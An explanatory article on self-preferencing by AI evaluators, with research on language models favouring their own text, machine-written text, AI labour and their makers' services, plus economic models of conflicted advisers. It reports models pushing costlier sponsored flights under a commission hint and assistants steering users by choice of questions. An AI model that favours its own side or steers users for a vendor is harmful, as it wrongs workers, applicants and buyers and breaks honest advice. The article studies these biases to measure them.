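# Self-preferencing when AI systems judge between humans and AI

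## What self-preferencing by an AI evaluator means

Self-preferencing means treating one's own products, outputs or affiliates better than their merit warrants when judging them against others. The term comes from competition law, where it describes companies ranking their own services above their rivals'. It also applies to AI evaluators, which are AI systems that score, rank, select or recommend people, work, tools or AI agents.

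Suppose an employer asks the assistant in its HR software to compare one of its customer-support workers with an AI agent, a program that answers customers' messages by itself. The vendor of the HR software also sells the agent. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to whatever text it receives. The employer gives the assistant a self-assessment that the worker wrote unaided and a summary of the agent's record that the vendor drafted with the same language model. The assistant recommends the agent.

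The recommendation may be correct. If it is wrong, the cause is hard to identify, because the agent's file is at once text from the assistant's own model, machine-written text, an argument for AI labor, and a pitch for the vendor's product. A bias toward any of these would produce the same recommendation, but the people harmed would differ.

### What the assistant might favor

The assistant might favor the agent's summary because its own model wrote it, which is called self-preference bias. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), define this as a model rating its own outputs above texts by people or other models when human annotators judge them equally good. The bias disadvantages everyone who wrote without that model, including people who used a competing one. Xu, Li and Jiang, in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025),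 simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Candidates whose résumé summary came from the evaluator's own model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own. The bias also harms employers, who miss good candidates because of how their summaries were written.

The assistant may have a broader bias toward machine-written text, whichever model wrote it. Laurito and colleagues named this AI–AI bias and warned in *AI-AI Bias* (2024) that it could amount to discrimination "against humans in general". It would disadvantage people who write for themselves. The support worker could protect herself from AI–AI bias by running her self-assessment through any chatbot, but with self-preference bias she would need to guess which chatbot the assistant favors.

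A preference for one's own writing is easy to confuse with a preference for machine-written text in general, because a model that likes all machine-written text will also like its own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed data from Laurito and colleagues to separate the two. Five models had written descriptions of products, papers and films, then chosen between those descriptions and human-written ones. After adjusting for how appealing each model's writing was and how strongly each model favored machine text in general, Żatuchin found that models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies, ran from −0.8 to 4.6 points. Because that range includes zero, the data do not show that the models favored their own prose in particular. The shared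 preference for machine text was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question bears on its business.

Even if the assistant saw only performance figures for the worker and the agent, and no prose, it could still favor AI labor as such, meaning work done by an AI system that a person could otherwise be paid to do. Choosing an algorithm over a human more than their records justify is usually called algorithm appreciation, and the opposite is algorithm aversion. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) reports a 2024 test in which eight models saw ten past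 predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, then chose which of the two to bet on. One had an accuracy of 90% and the other 50%. Most of the models were better at picking the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm. When Bo and colleagues repeated the test in January 2026, newer models picked the stronger predictor more reliably, and the tilt toward algorithms had shrunk to borderline significance. Where the tilt exists, it harms the support worker and everyone else in her line of work, no matter which company makes the agent. It also harms customers if she was the better of the two.

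Finally, the assistant might favor the agent because of who sells it. This is vendor bias, a model's excess preference for the products or services of its maker or its maker's partners. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) had models write software that needed some outside service, such as cloud storage or translation. They measured how often each model picked a service from its maker or its maker's partner, then subtracted how often unaffiliated models picked that company's services on the same tasks. The excess reached 18.8 percentage points for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash when it wrote code directly from a prompt. Vendor bias harms rival vendors, and it harms buyers who end up with a worse product or one that is hard to switch away from. Whether it harms a worker depends on what the agent is compared with. If the employer had already decided to automate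 and was choosing between two agents, vendor bias would do her no further harm. In the example, the only agent on offer is the vendor's, so the bias harms her directly.

### Where the favor comes from

One source of self-preferencing is a disposition the model acquires in training. This disposition need not show up everywhere the model is used, because the system prompt can differ. A system prompt contains standing instructions that the company deploying a model places before the user's messages, usually where the user can't see them. People use models either in a consumer app such as ChatGPT, where the model's maker supplies the system prompt, or through a programming interface (API), where another company's software sends text to the model with its own system prompt or none.

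Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found by accident that a model's self-preference can differ between its consumer app and its programming interface. They gave models a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to write one of two AI names beside each. In the app, GPT-4o's pairings favored GPT over Claude about 90% of the time. Through the programming interface, the figure was 51%, no different from chance, probably because nothing there identified the model as ChatGPT. Adding a line to the system prompt that said it was ChatGPT raised the figure to 91%, and a line that said it was Claude lowered it to below 1%. The researchers found a similar but much smaller shift when models rated job candidates who had praised one AI product and dismissed another. So the preference came from training, but the system prompt determined which AI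 it favored. An employer cannot assume that a result from a chatbot's public website holds for an HR assistant built on the same model.

The deploying company can also tell the assistant to favor certain options. The HR vendor's system prompt might tell the assistant to bring up the agent whenever a manager asks about staffing. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a similar instruction with a simulated flight-booking assistant. The system prompt suggested, without insisting, that the assistant prioritize airlines that paid the booking company a commission. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as an otherwise similar one, and 18 of 23 models recommended it more than half the time. Under the same wording, rates varied from 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus, which suggests that the result depends on both the instruction and how readily the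 model goes along with a commercial hint.

A business incentive can also shape the product's design without changing the model. The HR vendor decides which agents the assistant can look up, what data it receives about each, and which measure comes first in the comparison. If the assistant gets detailed figures on the vendor's own agent and none on competing ones, and reports cost per message but not how many customers have to write in again, even a model with no bias would recommend the vendor's agent. Some of these choices look harmless to the people making them. Xu and colleagues give the example of using the same or similar models to write documents and to judge them. Testing the model outside the product would not reveal the effects of such choices, and retraining it would not fix them.

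### Why biased output does not prove intent

A skewed recommendation alone doesn't show that the company behind the model planned it. In one of the tasks that Catal and colleagues set, a program had to pass messages between its parts. Amazon's models used Amazon's messaging service, and every other model used Google's. A Google model that picks Google here has made the same choice as most of its competitors' models, probably because the service is popular or well documented. The Amazon models' choice looks more suspicious, but it could have come from training data that happened to include a lot of Amazon documentation. Catal and colleagues state that their results are not evidence of intent or of any particular mechanism inside the models.

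A model acting as judge can appear to favor its own answers when it is actually unsure which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked at cases in which a judge had preferred its own wrong answer to another model's right one. Because the judge had failed the question itself, it may have been close to guessing. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from another model and measured how often the judge voted for that instead. Only about half of the earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant against this comparison.

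Evidence of intent has to come from other sources, such as the wording of a system prompt, a company's internal messages, or records of what its engineers chose to reward in training. The support worker is out of a job whether or not anyone finds such evidence, and the size of a bias can be measured without knowing why it exists.

### When choosing the AI is the right answer

An evaluator that recommends the AI agent nine times in ten is not biased if the agent does the job better nine times in ten. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues, 2026), people and 21 language models assigned tasks to a human or an AI after being told the expected accuracy of each. Picking the AI when its stated accuracy was higher is therefore not evidence of bias.

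In the same experiment, people counted more than accuracy as merit. Collins and colleagues also stated how much the human worker would enjoy the task, and participants treated about 3.5 points of enjoyment, on a 100-point scale, as equal to one point of accuracy. When the stakes were high, it took about 6 points. Most of the models put still more weight on accuracy than people did. A model like that will give more work to an accurate AI than a human manager would. But it will also give a tedious task to the person whenever the person is more accurate, which a model partial to AI would be unlikely to do. The model and the manager disagree about what makes a good assignment, and an employer has to settle that question before it can call any recommendation biased.

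How often models recommend AI is weak evidence of bias on its own, because nobody can say how often they should. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for advice on investments, study, careers and start-ups, and AI appeared in 75% of the five-item lists. For that reason, they call this prominence rather than bias. They use "bias" for a different result, on salaries, where government records give the correct figures. The models overestimated pay in AI-related jobs by 7.5 percentage points more than in closely matched jobs outside AI (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.8).

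A claim of bias therefore needs some benchmark of merit, and researchers have three main ways to get one. They can make quality equal by construction. Xu and colleagues took 2,245 real résumés from before AI writing tools were common and replaced only the opening summary with a model's version, so that both versions described the same person with the same history. They then computed two gaps:

- P(chosen | evaluator's own text) − P(chosen | other text)
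- P(chosen | evaluator's own text, and the better text) − P(chosen | other text, and the better text)

A raw difference in selection rates can be large simply because the model's summaries may be clearer. A difference that remains when comparing only texts that deserved to win is much harder to excuse. For GPT-4o judging its own summaries against human ones, Xu and colleagues put this second gap at 82 percentage points after statistical adjustment for length, tone, vocabulary and similar features. That corresponds to choosing its own version about 91% of the time and the human version 9%.

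Statistical adjustment accounts only for the features that were measured, so Xu and colleagues also used blind human judgment. They recruited 18 people online to compare summaries without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The three models they tested this way still chose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the human-written ones. This is better evidence, but the panel was small, and people's preferences between summaries don't show who would do the job well.

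Later results come closest to that. The employer in the example could give the worker and the agent similar messages for a month and count how many customers had to write back. For some tasks, the results are available at once. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. It separated legitimate self-preference, where the model's own answer was right and the other wrong, from harmful self-preference, where the reverse was true. When the largest Qwen model tested voted for itself on mathematics problems that only one of the two models had solved, it was correct about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other right, it still voted for itself 86% of the time. A good overall record can hide a severe bias in the cases where the evaluator's own side should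 lose, which in the example are the cases where the support worker is the better choice.

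## Economic theory of advisers who sell what they recommend

Economists developed the theory of self-interested advice around mortgage brokers, financial advisers and doctors who accept gifts from drug companies. An HR vendor whose assistant recommends the vendor's own AI agent has the same conflict of interest. The economic models show how large such a conflict must be before it changes the advice, who is harmed, and what limits it.

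### A worked example of steering

Suppose a human worker produces work worth 100 to a client on each task and charges 60, so the client comes out 40 ahead. An AI agent produces work worth 80 at a price of 45, which leaves the client 35 ahead. The client should hire the human. But the adviser's owner sells the agent, and since each task costs it 30 to run, it earns 15. Let the adviser score each option by the client's net value plus w times the owner's margin:

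- Human: 40
- AI agent: 35 + 15w

The adviser recommends the agent once w exceeds one third, and the client then loses 5 on every task. At that threshold, the adviser still counts a dollar to the client three times as much as a dollar to the owner. An adviser can therefore put its client well ahead of its owner and still give bad advice when the options are close.

If the agent's price is p, its score is 80 − p + w(p − 30). At w = 1, the score is 50 whatever the client pays, so the vendor could raise the price from 45 to 60 without changing the recommendation. The client would then gain 20, half of what the human offers, while the vendor's margin would double to 30. At w = ½, the adviser would switch back to the human once the price passed 50. Above w = 1, raising the price makes the adviser favor the agent more.

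Clients limit how far the vendor can steer work to its own agent. None would knowingly pay more than 80 for work worth 80, and a client that tests the agent against the worker may object well before the price reaches 80. Suppose the client also subscribes to the vendor's HR software, and the vendor expects to earn 200 from that subscription. Steering one task earns the vendor 15, so it stops being worthwhile if there is more than a 7.5% chance that the client will find out and cancel. A client can also distrust the adviser, but then it loses useful advice as well.

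### What a distrustful client can still learn

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much an adviser can credibly tell a client who knows the adviser has a conflict of interest. The adviser has information that the client lacks, such as what share of a company's support work an AI agent could handle well. The client wants to automate exactly that share, but the adviser wants the client to automate somewhat more. The adviser can say anything without penalty, and the client cannot verify it.

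Under these conditions, the client cannot trust exact figures from the adviser. If the client believed them, the adviser would inflate them, and if the client corrected for the inflation, the adviser would inflate them further. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behavior, the adviser reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

The larger the conflict, the fewer ranges there can be. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for a simple case in which every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its ideal. If the adviser wants the share to be higher by an amount b, each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, and N ranges can exist only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. There can be at most seven ranges at b = 0.01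 and two at b = 0.12, where the boundary between them is 26%. In the two-range case, the client automates 13% of the work on hearing "low" and 63% on hearing "high", which are the midpoints of the ranges. An adviser who knows that the true share is 26% would like the client to automate 38%, which is halfway between those two responses. The adviser prefers the low response when the true share is below 26% and the high response when it is above, so it has no reason to lie about the range. Nothing the adviser says is informative once b reaches 0.25.

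This hurts the adviser too. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would choose the equilibrium with the most ranges if they had to choose before the adviser learned the truth. A vendor therefore has some reason to make its adviser more neutral, if clients can see that it has done so. But the whole argument assumes the client knows about the conflict and how large it is. An employer who doesn't realize the HR vendor profits from the agent will not discount the advice.

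### Steering by search order

An adviser can steer people without making a false statement, by choosing the order in which it shows the options. *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2007) models a monopoly intermediary that gives consumers access to two stores. Each consumer would get more from one of the stores, but only the intermediary knows which one. Consumers visit one store at a time, and each visit takes them some effort and earns the intermediary money. The intermediary chooses how often to send consumers to their preferred store first, and announces this publicly.

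A consumer sent to the wrong store may buy something there before going on to the right one, so diversion brings the intermediary extra revenue. It also drives away people for whom searching is costly, because they know that the recommendations are unreliable. Starting from perfectly accurate recommendations, a little diversion pays if

r₂ × [F(H) − F(L)] > r₁ × (H − L) × f(H)

Here r₁ is the intermediary's average revenue from a visit to the consumer's preferred store, and r₂ is its average revenue from a visit to the other store. The consumer gains H from a visit to the preferred store and L from a visit to the other. F(c) is the share of consumers whose cost per visit is at most c, and f is the density of those costs. The left side is the revenue from extra visits, and the right side is the revenue lost when people stop using the service.

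If all levels of search cost are equally common, the condition reduces to r₂ > r₁, so the intermediary diverts consumers whenever the less suitable store pays it more. It then diverts them as much as it can, until its recommendations are no better than a coin toss. If it went further, consumers would do better by visiting the store it had not recommended.

An intermediary that owns the stores still has an incentive to divert consumers, because the store's profit per visit replaces the fee. Hagiu and Jullien also identify a motive for diversion that can partly benefit consumers. By sending each store more visitors who are only mildly interested in its goods, the intermediary can push stores to lower their prices, which attracts more people to its service. Hagiu and Jullien (2013), in *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition*, found that platforms which charge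 consumers for access have weaker incentives to divert them. By that logic, an HR vendor that earns its money from subscriptions has less reason to steer than one that gives its assistant away and earns its money from agents.

The model probably understates the harm in hiring. A diverted shopper can still reach the right store after a longer search, but an employer that gives the job to the agent usually doesn't hire the worker as well.

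### Steering by commission

Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, study an independent adviser whom two sellers pay for each sale. The adviser knows better than the customer which product is likely to fit, and cares to some degree whether it does. Let s be the value that the adviser places on a suitable sale over an unsuitable one, measured in money. It recommends product A if the probability that A is the better fit is at least

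½ − (A's commission − B's commission) / 2s

When commissions are equal, the adviser recommends a product if the probability that it suits the customer is above one half, so the advice is sound. Inderst and Ottaviani show that two sellers with equal costs end up paying equal commissions. Sellers pay larger commissions to an adviser who cares little about suitability, but these offset each other, and the adviser still recommends the product more likely to suit the customer.

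This balance depends on both sellers being able to pay, so an adviser that sells one of the options is in this respect worse than a broker who takes money from every seller. In the worked example, the vendor's margin of 15 works like a commission on its own agent, and the human worker pays the adviser nothing. If s is 20, the threshold falls to 12.5%, so the adviser recommends the agent unless it is more than 87.5% sure that the human is the better fit. If s is 15 or less, it always recommends the agent.

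### When favoring one's own product is harmless or efficient

Favoritism does not harm the client when the vendor's product would have been chosen anyway, or when it only breaks a tie between equally good options. A vendor's product may well be the best choice for its existing customers, because it already works with their data. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models a merger between a company that develops an AI model and one that deploys it. The merged firm no longer pays itself a license fee, so it has more reason to adapt the model to the task. But if it must always use its own model, it cannot switch to a newcomer's model that would be cheaper to adapt. Efficiency is therefore a stronger defense for building the products together than for refusing to consider competitors' products.

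Even advice that costs the client money can increase the total gains. At w = 1, the adviser picks whatever is best for the client and vendor combined, which is the agent, with a total gain of 50 against 40 for the human. If the vendor refunded the client 10 per task, the client would gain 45 and the vendor would keep 5, so both would be better off than if the client had hired the human. Without a refund, the vendor gains at the client's expense.

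That calculation leaves out the worker's gain. If she would have accepted 45 for the task, 15 of the 60 she is paid is a gain to her, just as the vendor's margin is a gain to the vendor. Hiring her would then create a total gain of 55, compared with 50 from using the agent. A vendor that defends its adviser as efficient has to count what the worker loses.

Commissions can also improve the match between customers and sellers. A seller with lower costs can afford to pay a higher commission, so commissions direct business toward lower-cost sellers. An adviser who looked only at suitability would ignore these cost differences. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, if the adviser cares a great deal about suitability, the lower-cost seller gets too little business, and requiring advisers to disclose commissions reduces its share further. If the adviser cares little about suitability, the lower-cost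 seller can get too much business, and disclosure helps.

Favoritism also changes what the favored company offers. In *A model of biased intermediation*, De Cornière and Taylor (2019) consider sellers who compete for consumers guided by a biased intermediary. They argue that the result depends on whether the changes that make a sale more profitable are good for the buyer (congruence) or bad for the buyer (conflict). Under congruence, the favored company has an incentive to offer a better deal than its rival, and consumers can end up better off than with neutral advice. Under conflict, the favored company offers consumers a worse deal.

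Congruence usually arises when the vendor invests in quality. If steering brings the agent's vendor so much business that improving the product pays off, and the value of its work rises from 80 to 90 at the same price, the client comes out 45 ahead, which is better than with the human. Conflict usually arises over price, because a vendor whose customers arrive regardless can charge more. The same vendor may do both, so a regulator would need to know which effect is larger. Product improvements don't settle the matter, because self-preferencing can exclude competitors even when a company presents it as product design. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), a model of how AI companies could shut rivals out, cites work by the economist Massimo Motta showing this.

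### Advice that the client can never check

Inderst and Ottaviani give three reasons why an adviser might care about suitability: fines for unsuitable sales, the risk of losing future business, and professional ethics. A fine requires someone to establish that the sale was unsuitable, and losing business requires a client or regulator to notice. If nobody can judge the advice even afterwards, only ethics gives the adviser a reason to care. Economists call such services credence goods, and medical treatment is a standard example.

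Advice on whether to use a person or an AI often belongs in this category. The client in the worked example knows that it paid 45, but it may never learn that the human's work would have been worth 100, because she never did the task. Similarly, an employer may never learn how well a rejected job applicant would have performed. If the chance of discovery falls from 7.5% to 1%, the vendor's expected loss from steering is 2 per task, against a gain of 15. A trial in which the human and the AI do similar work would restore some of the evidence, but many clients won't pay for one on small tasks.

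Disclosure has a better theoretical case here. In Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani says disclosure is good policy when a broker's future reputation does not matter. Disclosure gives clients a reason to be suspicious, but they can't use it to work out which recommendations were wrong.

### AI agents that steer buyers

An AI agent that shops or hires for a user may also pursue the aims of developers, platforms and advertisers. Stocker and Lehr (2025) call these parties "shadow principals" in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*. One apparent solution is for users to bring their own agent instead of using the platform's. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* compares the platform's agent to rented bowling shoes, which are convenient and designed for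 the bowling alley.

A platform can profit from an agent's biases even when the agent is independent. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), the platform controls the order in which an agent sees products, and the agent favors whatever comes first. Sellers who bid more get the top positions, and the agent buys from them more often. The platform profits without needing to know about the bias. Because an AI agent repeats the same mistake across millions of purchases, exploiting that mistake is more profitable than exploiting the varied mistakes of human shoppers.

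An adviser can also steer users through the questions it asks before it ranks any options. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines a shopping assistant that asks mainly about the features on which a sponsored product does well. The user answers truthfully and the ranking follows from those answers, but the user never gets to mention what matters most. An HR assistant could favor AI over human workers in the same way, by asking a manager about response times and cost per message but never about difficult customers. The study used simulated shoppers, so it shows that the method can work, but not how often companies use it.

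Removing the bias would not protect every buyer. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, model an assistant that correctly shortlists the two best products for each shopper. The shoppers give too much weight to whichever attribute stands out, price or quality. Some who would have chosen a premium product over a basic one now see it next to a mid-range product. The quality gap is smaller, so the price gap stands out and they switch. This leaves them worse off, even though the premium product is still on the list and has become cheaper. An audit that checked only the ranking would find nothing wrong with the assistant. An AI agent that picked the best product itself would avoid the shoppers' error, but sellers would also change their prices in response, so not every buyer would gain.

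### Biases that serve nobody's profit

These economic models of steering all assume that someone gains from it. That assumption fits a company writing a system prompt or deciding which products its assistant can see, but it fits a language model's trained dispositions less well. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) found that language models favor well-known brands, with no sign that the brands pay the models' makers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), different models shopping from the same selection gave the same products very different market shares. A preference for résumés written by the evaluating model may likewise lead an employer to miss good candidates without earning the HR vendor anything.

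*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general-purpose assistant comparing several brands may have no reason to favor one merchant's revenue. That argument is weaker when the assistant's maker sells one of the options or takes a commission.

The worked example suggests a way to distinguish a profit motive from a disposition to favor AI. Suppose the adviser ignores its owner's margin and adds 6 points to any AI option. The agent scores 41 and beats the human, just as it would with w a little above one third. But if the agent's price rises by more than 1, this adviser switches to the human, while an adviser with w = 1 does not switch at any price. The fixed-bonus adviser would also favor a competitor's agent, on which its owner earns nothing. A selection rate alone, such as the excess that Catal and colleagues measured for models choosing their makers'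 services, is consistent with either explanation.

Rival commissions or the threat of losing customers can restrain a company that steers for profit, but they do little about a bias the company hasn't noticed. However, the company has less reason to resist correcting a bias that earns it nothing.

Language models also depart from the theory when they do have a stated interest. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models play the adviser in Crawford and Sobel's game, telling each one the true number, its own bias and how it would score. At the biases they tested, the theory allows between two and seven ranges, but the models tended to report the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference. The newer reasoning models were capable of strategic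 vagueness but used it only when prompted. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory predicts, they gave a correct range in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and condition.

If a model exaggerates by a constant amount, a client who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth, which would make the model a better adviser than the theory predicts. But at b = 0.12, an employer who takes the number at face value would believe that an AI agent could handle 62% of its support work when the true figure was 50%. The precision of the figure might also make it more convincing than a vague answer.

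## Experiments on machine-written and human-written work

Researchers test whether a model favors machine-written work by giving it two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model, and asking it to choose. A preference for the machine-written version is a bias only if that version is no better. Most of the disagreement about these experiments is over whether it is better, and the answer differs between products, scientific papers and résumés.

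### Products, papers and films

In *AI-AI Bias*, whose final version appeared in 2025, Laurito and colleagues used 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human texts were the shop's product descriptions, the papers' abstracts and plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five models then wrote competing versions. For the products, GPT-4 reduced each human description to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list, so both texts covered the same facts. For the papers, the models read everything except the abstract. The researchers specified a length because the models' abstracts were otherwise two to three times as long as the human ones. For the films, the models got only the title and the year.

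The same models then chose which product to recommend, which paper to include in a literature review and which film to buy. They were not asked which text was better written. Thirteen research assistants, six for each type of item, were given similar choices without knowing who had written what. The table shows how often people and models chose the item with the machine-written text.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
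|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Films | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

### What the human choices can show

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which models choose machine-written text more often than people do. For products, this comparison supports a finding of bias. People mostly preferred the human descriptions, while the models chose GPT-4's version 89% of the time. If people's choices track quality at all, GPT-4's description was the worse one in most pairs, and a better judge of quality than these human raters would have chosen it even less often than they did.

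The result for papers is open to another reading, because people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts. Suppose GPT-4 wrote the better abstract in 80% of the pairs. A judge who spots the better abstract with probability a will then choose GPT-4's at a rate of

0.8a + 0.2(1 − a)

Differences in accuracy alone could explain why people chose GPT-4's abstract in 61% of pairs and models chose it in 78%. Unbiased judges would produce those figures if people were right 68% of the time and models 97%. An early preprint of *AI-AI Bias* therefore called the result for papers inconclusive. It added that an abstract's style can be fair evidence about the paper because the abstract is a sample of how the paper is written, whereas a product description is hardly a sample of the product. The published version treats the gap as evidence of bias for papers too. GPT-3.5's abstracts give that view some support,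 since people were evenly split on them and models still chose them 60% of the time. But this 11-point difference is weak evidence because it comes from a comparison with only six raters, who could also answer that they had no preference.

Yu and colleagues raised a related objection in a published comment. In *Reply to Yu et al.*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) addressed the possibility that models simply communicate well. They pointed out that sellers often hire professionals to write product descriptions and that scientists work hard on their abstracts, so the human texts were not a weak comparison. They also argued that "effective" writing has no clear meaning if human readers are not the standard. In their view, text that persuades only other models is the risk they set out to study. They suggested a halo effect, in which an AI-like style leads the model to rate whatever the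 text describes more highly. They agreed that the human panel should be larger and more varied.

The experiment also doesn't show what the models were reacting to. Laurito and colleagues think part of the preference may be ordinary social prejudice against traces of the writer's class, region and first language, which human prose carries and machine prose mostly lacks. If so, the preference would mainly harm people who already face discrimination, who may also be the least able to pay for a good writing model.

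### Order effects

Many models tend to pick whichever option comes first. GPT-4 chose the first film 73% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B chose the first product at the same rate. Qwen 2.5 72B instead favored the second paper abstract, choosing the first only 40% of the time. Laurito and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders.

Swapping the order stops position from favoring either side, but it doesn't remove the effect on the estimate. Let q be the share of choices that position alone decides, and t the rate at which the model picks the machine's text in the remaining choices. Over both orders, the observed rate is

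q/2 + (1 − q)t

Order effects pull the observed rate toward 50% and can hide a strong preference. If position decides 80% of a model's choices and the model picks the machine's text in 90% of the rest, the observed rate is only 58%. For a model that picks the first option 73% of the time, position decides about 46% of choices, assuming it plays no part in the others. An observed rate of 70% for machine text would then mean that the model picked machine text in 87% of the choices decided by content.

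The corrected figure of 87% is not necessarily better than the observed rate. A model may choose by position exactly when it rates two texts about equally, in which case the 87% describes only the pairs where it clearly preferred one text. The observed rate is closer to what matters for the person whose text is competing, provided the employer or shop also varies the order of the texts.

### Résumés in a hiring test

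Xu and colleagues tested for self-preference in hiring, using 2,245 résumés from a résumé-building site. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary of 30 to 80 words based on the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the applicant's, in random order, and named the stronger candidate.

Xu and colleagues compute two gaps that are standard measures in research on algorithmic fairness. The raw gap is called statistical parity, and the gap among texts that deserved to win is called equal opportunity. Because the evaluator picks one summary from each pair, the raw gap equals 2p − 1, where p is the rate at which it picks its own. Eight of the nine models favored their own summaries, with gaps from 26 to 98 percentage points. A gap of 98 points means the model chose its own summary 99 times in 100.

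Nobody can observe directly which text deserved to win, so Xu and colleagues estimated the equal-opportunity gap with a regression. It adjusts for the style of the writing and for how closely each summary matches the rest of the résumé. The regression gives a coefficient β for the evaluator's own authorship, and the bias is

(e^β − 1) / (e^β + 1)

For GPT-4o, β is 2.305 and the bias is 82 points. The six larger models had biases between 67 and 82 points. The estimate depends somewhat on which features the regression includes. In a 2025 version of the study, Xu and colleagues used a different set of features and estimated GPT-4o's bias at 88 points.

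To compare the models' choices with human judgment, three raters blindly judged 30 pairs for each comparison. Only the pairs in which they preferred the applicant's summary can be evidence that a model rejected a better human-written one.

A more serious problem is that the models' summaries often contained more information than the applicants' own. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the applicant wrote mainly about wanting a customer service job and being good at solving problems. GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé mentioned a university degree, fluency in English and Twi, and work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The evaluator saw only the two summaries. A human recruiter might well have picked GPT-4o's version too, and controls for tone and vocabulary would only partly account for that choice.

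Xu and colleagues ran a second test that largely deals with this problem. They told each model to polish the applicant's own summary without adding or removing facts, then repeated the comparison. The table gives the bias in percentage points after adjustment for quality, calculated from their regression results.

| Evaluator | Model wrote a new summary | Model polished the applicant's summary |
|---|---|---|
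| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |
| Mistral 7B | 28 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −1 | −6 |

The bias shrank for every model that had shown one, by about two fifths for GPT-4o and Qwen. Extra information probably accounts for part of the original result. But even when the facts were the same, GPT-4o chose the version it had polished about 90% of the time, or about three times in four after adjustment for quality. Polishing also resembles what applicants do with chatbots, so the right-hand column is probably the better guide to hiring.

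### When both texts come from models

If models mainly favored their own writing, they should also favor it over writing by other models, but the evidence for this is weaker and mixed. After adjustment for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries by about 16 points over Llama 3.3's and 12 over GPT-4o's. Llama showed little preference. GPT-4o had the largest bias against human summaries of any model, yet it preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own by 18 points. When the models polished existing summaries, GPT-4o preferred both other models' versions to its own, by 21 and 25 points. Measured against the human raters, no model showed a statistically significant preference for itself, though with so few pairs the estimates were very uncertain.

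GPT-4o's choices fit AI–AI bias better than a preference for its own text. A model that favors machine-written summaries in general will reject the human one and may still prefer another model's version to its own. Żatuchin's reanalysis of the product, paper and film data also suggested AI–AI bias. An applicant may therefore gain most of the advantage by using any capable chatbot, without having to guess which model the employer uses. DeepSeek-V3 is the main exception.

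### From pairs of résumés to shortlists

Employers usually choose several people from a pool, so Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting. They ran 30 rounds for each of 24 occupations. In each round they drew five candidates and entered each one twice, once with the candidate's own summary and once with one written by the evaluator. The evaluator (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Llama 3.3 70B) then picked four of the ten entries for interviews. If wording made no difference, an average of two of the four would have had machine-written summaries.

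Xu and colleagues report an advantage of 23% to 60% for machine-written résumés, averaged over the three models for each occupation. It was largest in sales and accounting, and smallest in automotive and agricultural jobs. They describe it as a higher chance of making the shortlist, but they plot the percentage for machine-written résumés minus the percentage for human-written ones. If those are shares of the four places, a gap of 23 points means about 2.5 places for machine-written résumés and 1.5 for human-written ones. A gap of 60 points means 3.2 places and 0.8, which gives machine-written résumés four times the chance of being shortlisted.

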